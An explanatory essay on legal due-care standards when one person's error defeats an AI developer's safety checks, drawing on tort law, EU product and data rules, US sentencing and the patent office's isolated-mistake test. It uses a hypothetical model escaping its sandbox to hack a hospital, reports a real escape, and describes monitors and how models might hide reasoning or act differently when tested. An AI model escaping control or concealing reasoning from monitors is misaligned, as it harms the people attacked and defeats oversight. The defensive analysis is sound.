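# Due-care standards for AI safety failures caused by isolated human error

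## The question and the legal terms it needs

Organisations that do dangerous work depend on checks run by people. When one person's error defeats a check and harm follows, a court or regulator has to decide whether the organisation was itself at fault. Some legal tests excuse an organisation whose checks normally worked. The best known is the European Patent Office's test of an isolated mistake within a normally satisfactory system. Developers of powerful AI models now run their own safety checks, and a developer whose check fails may well offer the same excuse.

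Suppose an engineer at an AI company enters one wrong value while editing the settings for a training run. The error cuts off all data to the monitor, a program that reads what the model does during training and raises an alert at signs of danger. The monitor keeps running, so the staff on duty see no alerts and assume nothing is wrong. Nine days later the model escapes its test environment and breaks into a hospital's network. Equipment fails, and patients are injured. The company argues that its system was sound because it had a monitor that had worked for a year, and that one person got one setting wrong.

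The question is whether the company took due care, and who has to prove it. The monitor on a running model had stopped reporting, and nobody at the company noticed for nine days because it had built nothing to detect the failure. The company's answer makes one claim about the engineer and another about the system, and the first can be true even if the second is false.

The hospital is invented, but the escape has a precedent. In July 2026 an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and hacked another company's online database. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes this as the first known case of its kind. Work on models like that is high-risk development, meaning AI development that could cause severe harm, whether or not the developer ever sells the model. The EU's AI Act uses "high-risk" more narrowly, for listed uses of AI such as recruitment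 and credit scoring, and a model still in training may have none of those uses.

### The legal terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from tort law, the rules on remedies for wrongful harm. Due care, also called reasonable care, is the care that an ordinarily reasonable and prudent person would take in the same or similar circumstances, according to FindLaw's *Due Care*, an entry from a Merriam-Webster law dictionary. To avoid mistyping a setting, a prudent person would check more carefully in the monitor of a model that can hack into hospitals than in a photo-sharing app. The standard can also depend on the defendant's profession. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that American law holds motorists to reasonable care and doctors to the stricter standard that prevails in the medical community. Some of the scholars Ramakrishnan cites would hold AI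 developers to a professional standard modelled on the one for doctors.

To succeed in a negligence claim, the injured patients would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty by failing to take due care, that they suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused it. Bodily injury easily meets the third requirement. If the model had only cost the hospital revenue, the claim would be weaker, because courts are less willing to compensate purely economic loss. Causation could be harder to prove, because the patients must show that they would have escaped injury but for the breach. If the model needed ten minutes to reach the hospital and a working monitor would have taken thirty to alert anyone, the monitor's failure may have made no difference. In Ramakrishnan's view, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly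 applies to AI developers under existing American law, so for now their liability depends largely on what due care requires of them.

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. If it governed the scenario, the company would pay however good its checks were, and nobody would need to argue about whether the engineer was careless. The familiar example is products liability, which makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries the product causes. But the company has not sold its model to anyone. Ramakrishnan argues that products liability therefore leaves a gap where developers use models internally, and that, in any case, a lapse by staff who monitor a model is not a defect in the model's design. He defends negligence as the main rule partly because strict liability could discourage developers from releasing useful capabilities. On his reading of the literature, most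 scholars who write about AI liability prefer some stricter rule.

Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, whatever care the employer itself took. It rests on the employment relationship and needs no wrongdoing by the employer, as Crenshaw, in *Accidents Happen, But Who’s Responsible?*, points out. A claimant has to show that the employee was negligent, that the defendant employed that person, and that the employee was doing the employer's work at the time. The company in the scenario could hardly dispute the last two. "One of our engineers was careless" would then concede most of the claim. It could still argue that the engineer was not careless at all, since not every unintentional act that causes injury is negligent, and Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials, notes that whether one was is almost always a question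 for the jury. (Some scholars also use "vicarious liability" for proposals to make developers answer for the "torts" of their AI models. That is a different idea, with the model in the employee's place.)

An affirmative defence is one that the defendant must raise and prove, and it can excuse the defendant's conduct even if the claimant has established every element of negligence. If having a sound system were a defence of this sort, the company would have to produce its evidence: who reviewed the configuration change, how often anyone tested the monitor, and how earlier faults came to light. It would probably lose if it had kept no such records. In an ordinary negligence claim, the patients must prove carelessness, and a company that says its system was sound is only denying their allegation.

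That difference matters a lot when the company holds nearly all the records. Ramakrishnan calls a version of this the proof-of-breach problem. He worries less that good claims would fail than that the cost of proving them would push claimants into poor settlements or keep them from suing. He proposes that a claimant who shows that a model plainly malfunctioned should get to the jury on that fact alone. Under a more aggressive version, the developer would then have to persuade the jury that it had taken care, which would put the company in the scenario in much the same position as if it had raised an affirmative defence.

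### Kinds of human error

"One person erred" could describe several different events. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, separates errors, which are unintentional, from violations, which are deliberate breaches of a rule. Its guidance for employers divides errors into slips, lapses and mistakes.

A slip is an action carried out wrongly, as when an engineer means to switch off the monitor on a small test run but types the name of the large run. A lapse is a forgotten step, as when the engineer pauses the monitor for maintenance and never restarts it. Both tend to happen in familiar work that people do without much concentration. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out correctly. For example, the engineer removes the old monitor on purpose, wrongly believing that a newer one already covers the run. A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule. The engineer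 knows that a colleague must approve every change but skips the approval because it is three in the morning and the idle run is wasting money. Lawyers use "mistake" more loosely than safety specialists do, so the "isolated mistake" of the patent office test can be a slip or a lapse.

The distinction affects what a careful employer would have done beforehand. According to HSE, training does not eliminate slips and lapses, but better design can make them rarer and less damaging. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, adds checklists, fewer interruptions, active supervision and independent checking of completed work. So a company that relied on a training course to keep engineers from mistyping settings chose the wrong protection. Training does help against mistakes, which come from inexperience or poor information, and NOPSEMA regards discipline as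 the wrong response to them. Violations can make it harder for an employer to blame the individual, because HSE finds that they are usually well-meant and often arise from badly designed tasks or unworkable rules. If half the night shift skips the approval step, the rule is probably at fault. HSE also warns that employers often treat mistakes caused by poor training as violations, and that some errors do not fit one category.

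An organisational failure is a fault in how an employer designed, staffed, supervised or checked the work, as opposed to one person's slip. The two often occur together. HSE lists conditions that make errors more likely, including time pressure, workload, distraction and poorly designed interfaces, and tells investigators to find out why a person failed rather than stop at "operator error". For the nine-day gap, investigators would ask whether the configuration tool accepted an impossible value without a warning, how long the engineer had been on shift, and whether somebody had made the same slip in the spring. The answers may all favour the company, since a rested, competent engineer with good tools can still type the wrong thing.

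HSE's first principle on human failure is that it "is normal and predictable", and HSE holds that such failure contributes to almost all accidents. Rasmussen (1999), a safety researcher, observed that accident analyses had often named human error as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases, typically an error by the pilot, operator or driver closest to the event. He added that investigators normally find several contributing errors and faults, because hazardous processes have several defences and more than one has to fail. This weakens the simple form of the company's argument. If most accidents involve an individual's error, the presence of one is very little evidence of whether the organisation was careful, and an employer can plan for an error it can predict. The company can fairly reply that careful organisations have errors too, so the engineer's slip does not by itself prove bad organisation.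 A claim that the chance of such a slip was one in a million would be weaker, because HSE lists precise, very low error probabilities with no documented data behind them among the common pitfalls.

### Where people enter the safety checks

The most important checks in AI development are dangerous-capability evaluations, reviews of changes to training, tests of safeguards, and monitoring. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts for the UK government, recommends layering several approaches, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Much of the public detail comes from OpenAI, which tightened its procedures after the July incident. Its accounts describe what the company intends, so they are decent evidence of what a developer considers feasible but much weaker evidence of how reliably its staff carry it out.

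**Dangerous-capability evaluations** measure whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as break into protected computers. People choose the tasks, set up the test and interpret the result, and other checks can depend on their interpretation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring rule to all use of its Astra model with tools after determining, on 7 August, that the model might have critical hacking abilities. If an evaluator had misread the evidence, that extra monitoring might not have started. Ramakrishnan notes that developers often struggle to draw out everything a model can do before they release it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that in tests of how a model behaves, the model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. An evaluator who takes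 the score at face value makes what HSE calls a mistake, a bad judgement carried out correctly.

**Reviews of training changes** cover the data, the settings and the scoring. In reinforcement learning, the stage where developers train a model by rewarding good results, programs called graders assign the scores. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the company's September 2026 guidelines, which include manual review of training data alongside automated cleaning. OpenAI also advised against letting automated graders see the model's step-by-step reasoning. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out the incriminating parts, and some monitors depend on reading that reasoning. An engineer who gets one grader setting wrong could therefore weaken the monitoring without changing the monitor itself. This check also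 covers the edit in the hospital scenario, which a reviewer might have caught before it took effect.

**Safeguard tests** check whether the protections around a model hold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents that it intends to isolate them from. People still decide what the models attack and when to repeat the test. The September guidelines call for testing every service a model could touch during training, even a cache of internet pages. If someone leaves a service off the list, it goes untested, and a test run before a configuration change gives little assurance about the system afterward.

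**Monitoring** is the check that stopped in the scenario. Help Net Security describes a version in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and flag suspicious activity to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, so an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which a developer could cite when arguing about how much care is reasonable.

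The arrangement depends on someone being awake, reading the alert and acting on it, and HSE cautions employers against assuming that an operator will always be present, detect a problem and act at once. OpenAI's September guidelines reduce that dependence by having the system pause the run automatically as well as alert an on-call person. People still have to install the monitoring, connect it to each run and set its thresholds, and the engineer's error occurred during this setup. The timing was also bad, because OpenAI says it relies more heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes (sealed test environments) during training, when it is less certain that a model will behave as intended. Its layers of protection should also alert staff when one of them fails, but a monitor that has stopped receiving data will not report its own failure, so another program or person has to check that it is still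 working.

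## Deciding which consequences a sound system can excuse

The company whose monitor went silent for nine days may face several consequences at once. The injured patients will want compensation, a regulator may seek a fine, and a prosecutor may seek a conviction, after which a court would have to choose a sentence. Sometimes an error costs an organisation a legal right instead, as when a patent application lapses because somebody missed a deadline. The argument that the system was sound and one person slipped is a good answer to some of these consequences and almost useless against others, so anyone judging it should first ask what the company wants to be excused from.

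As a rough guide, a sound system is weakest as a defence against claims for compensation and stronger against punishment. If the company does not pay for the patients' injuries, the patients bear the cost, and their loss is the same however good the company's checks were. Punishment depends more on blame, and an organisation that took care is less to blame.

### Damages for an employee's slip

A competent lawyer for the patients will plead two claims. The first is that the company was itself careless, for example because it built nothing to detect a dead monitor. Good evidence about the system bears directly on this claim and might defeat it. The second is that the engineer was careless and that the company, as employer, is liable for that carelessness. This claim is vicarious, so a year of faultless monitoring is no defence to it.

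Arguing that a failure was one engineer's isolated mistake is risky in a damages case, because blaming the engineer helps to prove that the employer is vicariously liable. Lawyers usually justify vicarious liability by pointing out that the employer profits from the work, can insure against accidents and can change how its staff do the job, whereas the engineer probably could not pay for one patient's intensive care.

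A developer has a few defenses that do not depend on its safety system. If the person who erred worked for an outside evaluation firm, the developer is usually not vicariously liable, because the doctrine covers employees and generally not independent contractors. Courts look at who actually controlled the work, though, and American courts make exceptions for especially dangerous activities. The developer could also argue that a mistyped setting is too remote from a hospital's equipment failing, given everything the model did in between. That argument was stronger before the OpenAI escape of July 2026. Finally, the developer can argue that the engineer's slip was not negligent.

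### Whether a slip counts as negligence

Mark Grady, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought that American courts mostly reject that last argument. His *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (1994) starts from a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case. Under the formula, a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the harm it would have prevented (L) multiplied by the probability of that harm (P), or B < P × L. Suppose that having a second engineer review each settings change costs $50 and removes a one-in-100,000 chance of a $100 million disaster. The review is worth $1,000, so a company that does without it is negligent. If a third reviewer would remove only a one-in-ten-million chance, that review is worth $10, and the company can decline it.

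The formula determines which precautions a careful company adopts and how often it takes them, but not what happens when someone forgets to carry out a precaution the company was right to adopt. Grady observes that even a reasonable inspector who has to check an aircraft's cargo door before every takeoff may forget once or twice over a lifetime of inspections. Doing a task correctly ten thousand times in a row costs more than ten thousand times as much as doing it once, because consistency is itself costly. At some point, reducing lapses further would cost more than it saved.

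Grady calls an inadvertent departure from the required rate of precaution a compliance error, and he claims that courts usually treat it as negligence even where perfect compliance would cost too much. He describes the result as a "pocket of strict liability" inside the negligence rule, and he developed the idea in a 1998 article, *Efficient Negligence*. His main example is *Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement Co.* (1931), in which a roller coaster needed an employee to brake each car at one curve. The employee failed to brake one car, it left the track, and a federal appeals court held that the failure was negligence in itself. Grady adds that a surgeon who forgets to count the sponges cannot ask the jury to forgive an innocent mistake, and that he knows of no driver who ran a red light and escaped liability with that excuse.

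Driving shows how demanding such a rule is. Grady cites an estimate that a driver makes an error every two miles but has a collision only once every 61,000 miles, or about 30,000 errors per collision. Nearly all of those errors are harmless because other drivers react, the road is wide enough or nobody is there. A driver whose error causes a crash is still liable, however ordinary the error was. Grady had argued earlier that advanced technology increases the amount of negligent behaviour. AI safety checks could have the same effect, because each check a developer adds makes a disaster less likely but also gives its staff another step they can forget.

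William Landes and Richard Posner, who pioneered the economic analysis of tort law, explained the same cases differently. They borrowed from the economist Peter Diamond the idea that care has a random element, so a driver can aim at the right level of attention and still drift over the centre line. They argued that an all-knowing court would excuse that driver, whose average care was good enough, and that real courts impose liability only because measuring that average is too costly. Grady replies that courts do excuse people who truly lose control. In *Zabunoff v. Walker* (1961), for example, a Californian court cleared a driver who crashed because of a sneeze. In his view, courts penalise people for failing to be perfectly consistent.

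This disagreement matters more for AI developers than for drivers, because developers keep better records. A crash leaves little evidence of how the driver drove last year, but an AI company may have a log of every settings change its engineers made. Suppose the log shows four errors in 20,000 changes, three of which a colleague caught within the hour. If Landes and Posner are right, the log ought to help the company, because it gives the court information it normally lacks. If Grady is right, the log will not help, because courts require perfect compliance even from people with a low error rate. The sponge cases support Grady's view, since surgeons presumably count correctly nearly every time, yet their records do not seem to protect them from liability.

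Still, Grady's evidence is thin, and he offers the rule as a hypothesis with "a modest amount of evidence" beyond the roller coaster. He also reports a contrary case, *Myers v. Beem* (1985), in which a lawyer forgot to file a client's claim against a hospital until it was too late and admitted to having "screwed up". The jury found for the lawyer anyway, and a Colorado appeals court let the verdict stand because the law does not require lawyers to be infallible. Juries decide most negligence cases, so they may be granting some of the forgiveness that Grady finds missing from the rules, without setting precedent.

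*Kehoe* can also be read as a case about design. The amusement company let its passengers' lives depend on one employee braking every car at one curve, with nothing to stop a car that the employee missed. A court could have reached the same result by finding an organisational failure, without a rule requiring perfect compliance. The company in the hospital scenario has the same design problem.

On balance, a developer should expect courts to treat a mistyped setting as negligence and hold the company liable as the employer. Its chances are better when the error was a professional judgement, such as an evaluator's reading of an ambiguous test, though the line is not clear, since the lawyer in *Myers* had simply forgotten a date. American courts also allow juries to excuse a lapse made in an emergency. According to Grady, that exception applies when the claimant or another defendant created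 the emergency, so an on-call engineer who pressed the wrong button while the company's own model was escaping would not obviously qualify.

### Damages for a defective product

A developer that sells its model can also face strict liability. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries still say "after 9 December", as the original text did. The old law covered only products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product launched that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrects the date, and the EU published it in May 2026.

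Software now counts as a product whether or not it comes inside a physical object. Recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024). Only non-commercial free and open-source software is exempt. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

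The Directive protects only natural persons. If a model on sale had caused the hospital's troubles, the patients could claim for their injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, but the hospital could not claim for its wrecked equipment.

Due care is not one of the defences in Article 11. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, that the defect probably arose afterwards, that the defect resulted from obeying legal requirements, or that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The remaining defences protect distributors, makers of components and people who modify someone else's product. None of these defences covers an isolated mistake in a sound system.

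The defence that a defect arose after launch has a large exception for software. A manufacturer cannot use it when the defect came from software or an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If an engineer accidentally disables a safeguard in an update six months after launch, the developer is therefore exposed to liability just as it would be for an error before launch. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a parliamentary summary of the German bill, the government's reason is that manufacturers that can still update a product can still prevent defects in it.

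The defence about scientific knowledge, usually called the development risk defence, comes closest to excusing a careful developer, but it depends on what anyone could have discovered, however hard the company tried. A developer might succeed with it if its model had a dangerous ability that no existing evaluation could reveal. It would fail if a suitable evaluation existed and an employee misread the result. Countries can also withhold the defence, within limits. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a tracker by Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025, updated August 2026), lists nine countries that chose to keep it, some with exceptions for particular sectors, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

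It is less clear whether the new rules cover a model that the developer never sells. American products liability leaves a gap there, as Ramakrishnan argued. The Directive may narrow it, because "manufacturer" includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and a product enters service when someone first uses it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A model that writes code for the developer's own staff in Dublin arguably meets that definition. A model still in training probably does not, since testing may not count as use, and a model that has run only in California has not entered service in the EU. The company in the hospital scenario would have a good argument based on where and how it used the model, but the quality of its checks would still be irrelevant.

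Those checks are also evidence. A claimant with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and can presume one where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions, and good test records could help, but only by showing that the product was safe.

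These rules take effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany and Latvia bring the number that have finished to at least five. Germany published its new Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), and Latvia's parliament adopted a law two days later. The parliament's announcement, Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu, ko radījušas nekvalitatīvas preces vai pakalpojumi*, mentions AI systems by name.

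Sweden is running slightly late. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027. Ireland had still published no draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The EU rules do not apply directly in member states, as Freeman and colleagues explain, so a claimant in a late country has to rely on existing national law until the legislature acts.

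Britain may also bring software and AI systems under strict product liability. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed this in October 2026, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). British law has not yet changed, as the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and a final report should follow late that year.

### Damages for misuse of personal data

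Data protection law has the clearest ruling on a company that blames its own staff, *GP v juris GmbH* (C-741/21), which the EU Court of Justice decided on 11 April 2024. A German lawyer had told the legal database company juris to stop using his personal data for marketing, but he kept receiving advertising leaflets addressed to him by name. He sued for compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which exempts a company that proves it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

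The company's defence was very close to the isolated-mistake argument. It said it had a system for handling objections, and that the delay happened either because an employee had not followed instructions or because acting sooner would have been excessively expensive. The Court held that a company cannot escape liability merely by pointing to a failure by someone acting under its authority. The GDPR requires a company to ensure that its staff handle data only on its instructions, and the Court reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if an employee's disobedience were enough to excuse the company. To be exempt from liability, a company has to show that its own breach did not cause the damage.

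An AI developer could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a chatbot company lets users opt out of having their conversations used for training, and an engineer forgets to apply the latest opt-outs before a run. Under *juris*, the company cannot defend itself by proving that its opt-out process worked for the previous thirty runs. The users would still have to prove that they suffered damage, because the Court also held that a breach of the regulation alone does not entitle them to compensation. That requirement probably protects careful developers more than any argument about their systems would.

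### Fines, convictions and sentences

Under the same regulation, a company has more room to make this argument when an authority is deciding on a fine. In *juris* the Court refused to apply the criteria for fines to compensation, because fines punish and compensation repairs a loss. Those criteria include whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, and what technical and organisational measures the company had in place. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, December 2023), the Court held that an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement, although the company's managers need not have known about it. A sound system can therefore reduce a data protection fine, and might prevent one if nobody was negligent. Fines under AI statutes depend on each statute's wording.

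The mistyped setting is unlikely to lead to a criminal conviction under ordinary computer crime laws, which usually require intent or knowledge. A conviction is more plausible if an employee falsifies an evaluation result that the developer then sends to a government agency. In the United States, a federal court can convict the company for a crime an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had forbidden it. In Britain, by contrast, a company charged under the Bribery Act 2010 with failing to prevent bribery has a complete defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures, and a similar defence of reasonable procedures applies to the newer offence of failing to prevent fraud. Workplace safety law in both countries also has defences for employers who took proper precautions.

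Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult in sentencing, a convicted company can receive a lower fine if it had an effective compliance programme, meaning measures for preventing and detecting crime within the organisation. Section 8B2.1 requires the programme to be generally effective, but failure to prevent the offence "does not necessarily mean" that the programme was not generally effective. This is probably the closest that American criminal law comes to the idea of an isolated mistake in a normally satisfactory system.

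To earn the credit, an organisation must meet the requirements of section 8B2.1. It needs written standards, board oversight, a senior person with overall responsibility, and staff with enough resources and authority to run the programme day to day. It must train people, monitor and audit the programme, and let employees report problems without fear of retaliation. It must also discipline offenders, fix the weakness behind any crime it discovers, and reassess its risks periodically. A developer with a good compliance manual but no audits would not qualify. In most cases, a developer would also fail to qualify if its senior managers took part in the offence or deliberately ignored it, or if it delayed unreasonably before reporting the offence to the authorities.

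For a company that does qualify, the guidelines subtract three points from a culpability score that starts at five. The score sets the multipliers that the judge applies to a base fine. They run from 1.0 to 2.0 at five points and from 0.4 to 0.8 at two. On a base fine of $10 million, the range falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. The reduction is large, but it is mitigation and not a defence, because the conviction stands.

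Courts very rarely grant the reduction for an effective compliance programme. The US Sentencing Commission's thirty-year review of its guidelines for organisations, published in 2022, found that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received it. This may be partly because prosecutors tend not to charge companies with good programmes, in which case the figure understates what a good programme is worth. Even so, a developer should not plan on receiving the reduction.

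The isolated-mistake argument works best when a company is trying to recover a lost right. The European Patent Office can restore a patent application to an applicant who missed a deadline despite taking all due care, and the applicant can meet that test by showing that the cause was an isolated mistake in a normally satisfactory system. The applicant wants only its own right back, and although a competitor may have started to rely on the lapse, nobody has been injured.

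| Consequence | Does a sound system excuse? | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for an employee's negligence | No | Vicarious liability; *Kehoe*, as Grady reads it |
| Damages for the organisation's own negligence | Often, because it answers the allegation of carelessness | Ordinary negligence law |
| Damages for a defective product in the EU | No, though good records may help to rebut a presumption of defect | Directive 2024/2853, Articles 10 and 11 |
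| Damages for misuse of personal data in the EU | No, if the company merely blames its staff | *juris* (C-741/21) |
| Data protection fine in the EU | Partly: it can reduce the fine, and may prevent it if nobody was negligent | GDPR, Article 83; *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21) |
| Conviction in a US federal court | Generally no | Corporate liability for employees' crimes |
| Conviction in Britain for failing to prevent bribery or fraud | Yes, if the company proves that its procedures were good enough | Bribery Act 2010; Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 |
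| Workplace safety penalty | Sometimes | US and British workplace safety law |
| Sentence after a US federal conviction | Mitigation only | Sentencing Guidelines, §8B2.1 and §8C2.5 |
| Lost patent right | Yes, if the applicant proves due care | European Patent Office case law |

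## The European Patent Office test for an isolated mistake in a normally satisfactory system

The European Patent Office (EPO) grants patents under a treaty, the European Patent Convention, and applicants must meet a long series of deadlines. If nobody pays the renewal fee in time, the EPO treats the application as withdrawn. If the EPO refuses an application, the applicant has two months to appeal before the refusal becomes final. An applicant can therefore lose the right to an invention because a secretary wrote the wrong date in a diary.

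Article 122 of the Convention, in the *Common provisions governing procedure*, requires the EPO to restore the lost right of an applicant or patent owner who missed a deadline "in spite of all due care required by the circumstances having been taken". Lawyers call this re-establishment of rights. If a request for re-establishment succeeds, the missed deadline has no legal consequences. Applicants normally have two months from the day the cause of the failure ended to make the request. If they miss that deadline too, they cannot use Article 122 to excuse it.

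The boards of appeal, which hear appeals against the EPO's decisions, have worked out what "all due care" means in numerous cases. A case number such as T 1465/07 consists of a letter for the type of board (T for a technical board, J for the Legal Board), a serial number and a year. The boards' research service summarises the decisions in the EPO's *Case Law of the Boards of Appeal* (2025) and publishes abstracts of new ones every quarter.

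According to the EPO's chapter *E. Re-establishment of rights*, the boards take "all due care" to mean the care that an average, reasonably competent applicant or representative (the patent attorney who acts for the applicant) would take. One board added that a reasonable representative would at least apply known solutions to known problems. A party that meant to meet a deadline but missed it can show due care by proving exceptional circumstances, such as a sudden serious illness or, in T 549/24, an assistant's deliberate deception. Alternatively, it can prove that the cause was an isolated mistake within a normally satisfactory system.

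### Motorola and the origin of the phrase

The phrase comes from the EPO's *J 02/86, J 03/86* (1987), two appeals by the electronics company Motorola that the Legal Board decided together in October 1986. In March 1984 Motorola had filed two applications split off from an earlier one. Some renewal fees were due on the day of filing, but Motorola could still pay them with a surcharge until late September. It missed that deadline by one day for one application and three days for the other.

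The mistake arose from confusion over who was supposed to pay the fees. A British firm of patent attorneys had once handled all of Motorola's European applications, including the fees. In May 1981 Motorola told the firm to stop paying them, and from about November that year Motorola's own patent coordinator gave the payment instructions. Motorola made an exception for the two 1984 applications and used the British firm, which had handled the original application. The coordinator assumed that the firm would pay the fees, as it had before, and its standard letter, which wrongly promised payment, reinforced her belief.

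The EPO at first refused to restore the applications, on the ground that Motorola had not known the rules on fees for such cases. On appeal the company filed four sworn statements, and a board member asked what system Motorola used to make sure it paid its fees. The board accepted that the system was proper, that the coordinator was suitable for the job and that her mistake was understandable in the special circumstances. It held that Article 122 should ensure that "in appropriate cases" nobody loses a right through "an isolated procedural mistake within a normally satisfactory system".

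Nobody seems to have checked the coordinator's decisions, and the board did not discuss this, so Motorola might well lose under the later case law. At least one later board has also drawn the opposite conclusion from an unusual arrangement. In T 283/01 (2002), an applicant had deliberately departed from its normal procedure by sharing responsibility for one appeal with an outside representative. According to the EPO's case law book, the board thought due care required a special check on that appeal, with a realistic chance of catching a deadline that nobody had noted. The later view is more convincing because an organisation that deliberately departs from its routine knows that its usual safeguards may not cover the exception. The same is true of an AI developer that runs one experiment outside its standard training setup.

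### Showing that the system worked

The applicant has to make its case and prove it. In tort law terms, an isolated mistake is therefore closer to an affirmative defence than to a denial. The applicant must plausibly show that the office concerned had an effective system for monitoring deadlines at the relevant time. The boards consider only what the party did before the deadline expired, so improving the system afterwards does not help.

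Years of trouble-free operation count in the applicant's favour. The EPO's *Isolated mistake within a satisfactory system for monitoring time limits* lists several cases, including J 31/90, in which applicants relied on such a record. But in T 1764/08 the board held that merely claiming that no such mistake had happened before did not prove that the firm normally took care or had a satisfactory system. The board was surely right, since a firm with no system can go years without missing a deadline if it has few deadlines or good luck.

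A real record of reliability may not be enough either, as the EPO's *T 1465/07* (2008) shows. The EPO had refused a patent application from a research corporation at Indiana University. The corporation wanted to appeal, but its representative, whose London firm had about 17,000 due dates a year, found out on 19 June 2007 that the deadline had passed six days earlier.

The firm's records department entered each deadline in a backup diary, and the representative's secretary then entered it in the primary one. Every Monday the department sent out a list of approaching deadlines, and every Tuesday the secretary was supposed to compare it with a list she generated from the primary diary. In this case she never entered the appeal deadline in the primary diary, and she filed the papers away before the representative could review the dates as he usually did. She also did not compare the lists, and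 in June he discovered that she had not done so since joining him from another partner in early April.

The representative told the board that both diaries had been extremely reliable and that he could not recall either failing. The board accepted that years of efficient operation weigh in favour of a system, but held that they cannot outweigh the absence of a main feature such as an independent cross-check, and it rejected the request. This rule makes sense because a backup that nobody has yet needed produces a clean record whether or not it works. The representative's record showed that his secretaries seldom missed a date, but it was almost no evidence of what would happen when one did. The same is true of the monitor's year of good service in the hospital scenario.

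An earlier decision, T 869/90, was more lenient. A representative had calculated the last ten days of a deadline without anyone checking, and filed one day late. The board accepted "with some degree of doubt" that the system was satisfactory, because it appeared to have worked without problems until then and such an error had seemed extremely unlikely. It warned that the same gap in a similar future case might well count as a lack of care. The board in T 1465/07 disagreed with the decision outright. In its view, an organisation cannot wait for its first failure to learn that it needs a second check, at least when competent firms already know that they need one.

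### The independent cross-check

The boards expect at least one effective cross-check in a large firm that has many deadlines to monitor, a rule that goes back to J 9/86. In T 428/98 the board required one even in an office with six professionals, because deadlines were a major part of the work and a missed one hurt the client immediately. But in T 166/87 a corporate patent department with seven full-time staff did not need one, because its staff were reliable and worked closely together. According to the EPO, the board in T 428/98 called that ruling exceptional, and a developer with a few hundred employees could hardly rely on it.

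The exemption for small offices depends on how people work there. xepc.eu's *CLR III E 5.4.4.B Control mechanisms in small firms*, a reference page on the boards' case law, describes a representative and a secretary who had worked alone together for ten years. Their system consisted of case-by-case oral instructions and notes on the file. The board accepted it only because of those conditions.

The board in T 257/07 described a cross-check as independent if it involves another person or an automated system that alerts another person. Two diaries are not enough if one employee looks after both. The board in T 1465/07 explained that assistants fall ill, suffer stress or have problems at home, and that such problems can disable both systems if the same person is essential to each. In T 902/05 a firm entered every deadline twice but left a single supervisor to act on the entries, and the board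 found no dual control. The board in T 1962/08 accepted that a firm can build the check into a single system, as long as the check does not depend on the person who monitors the deadlines.

Some of the decisions describe what the second person should do. In T 828/94, which concerned the electronics company Philips, the board suggested that someone other than the representative and the assistant should check the computer near the due date and raise the alarm if it held neither a notice of appeal nor a decision not to appeal. In T 261/07, an outside delivery service received and distributed the mail on a patent owner's premises. The board held that an effective check would have required regularly comparing the mail room's database with the patent department's, which would have revealed a letter that reached the building but not the department. An AI developer could similarly compare its list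 of active training runs with the runs sending data to its monitor, and would then have noticed the nine-day silence on the first day.

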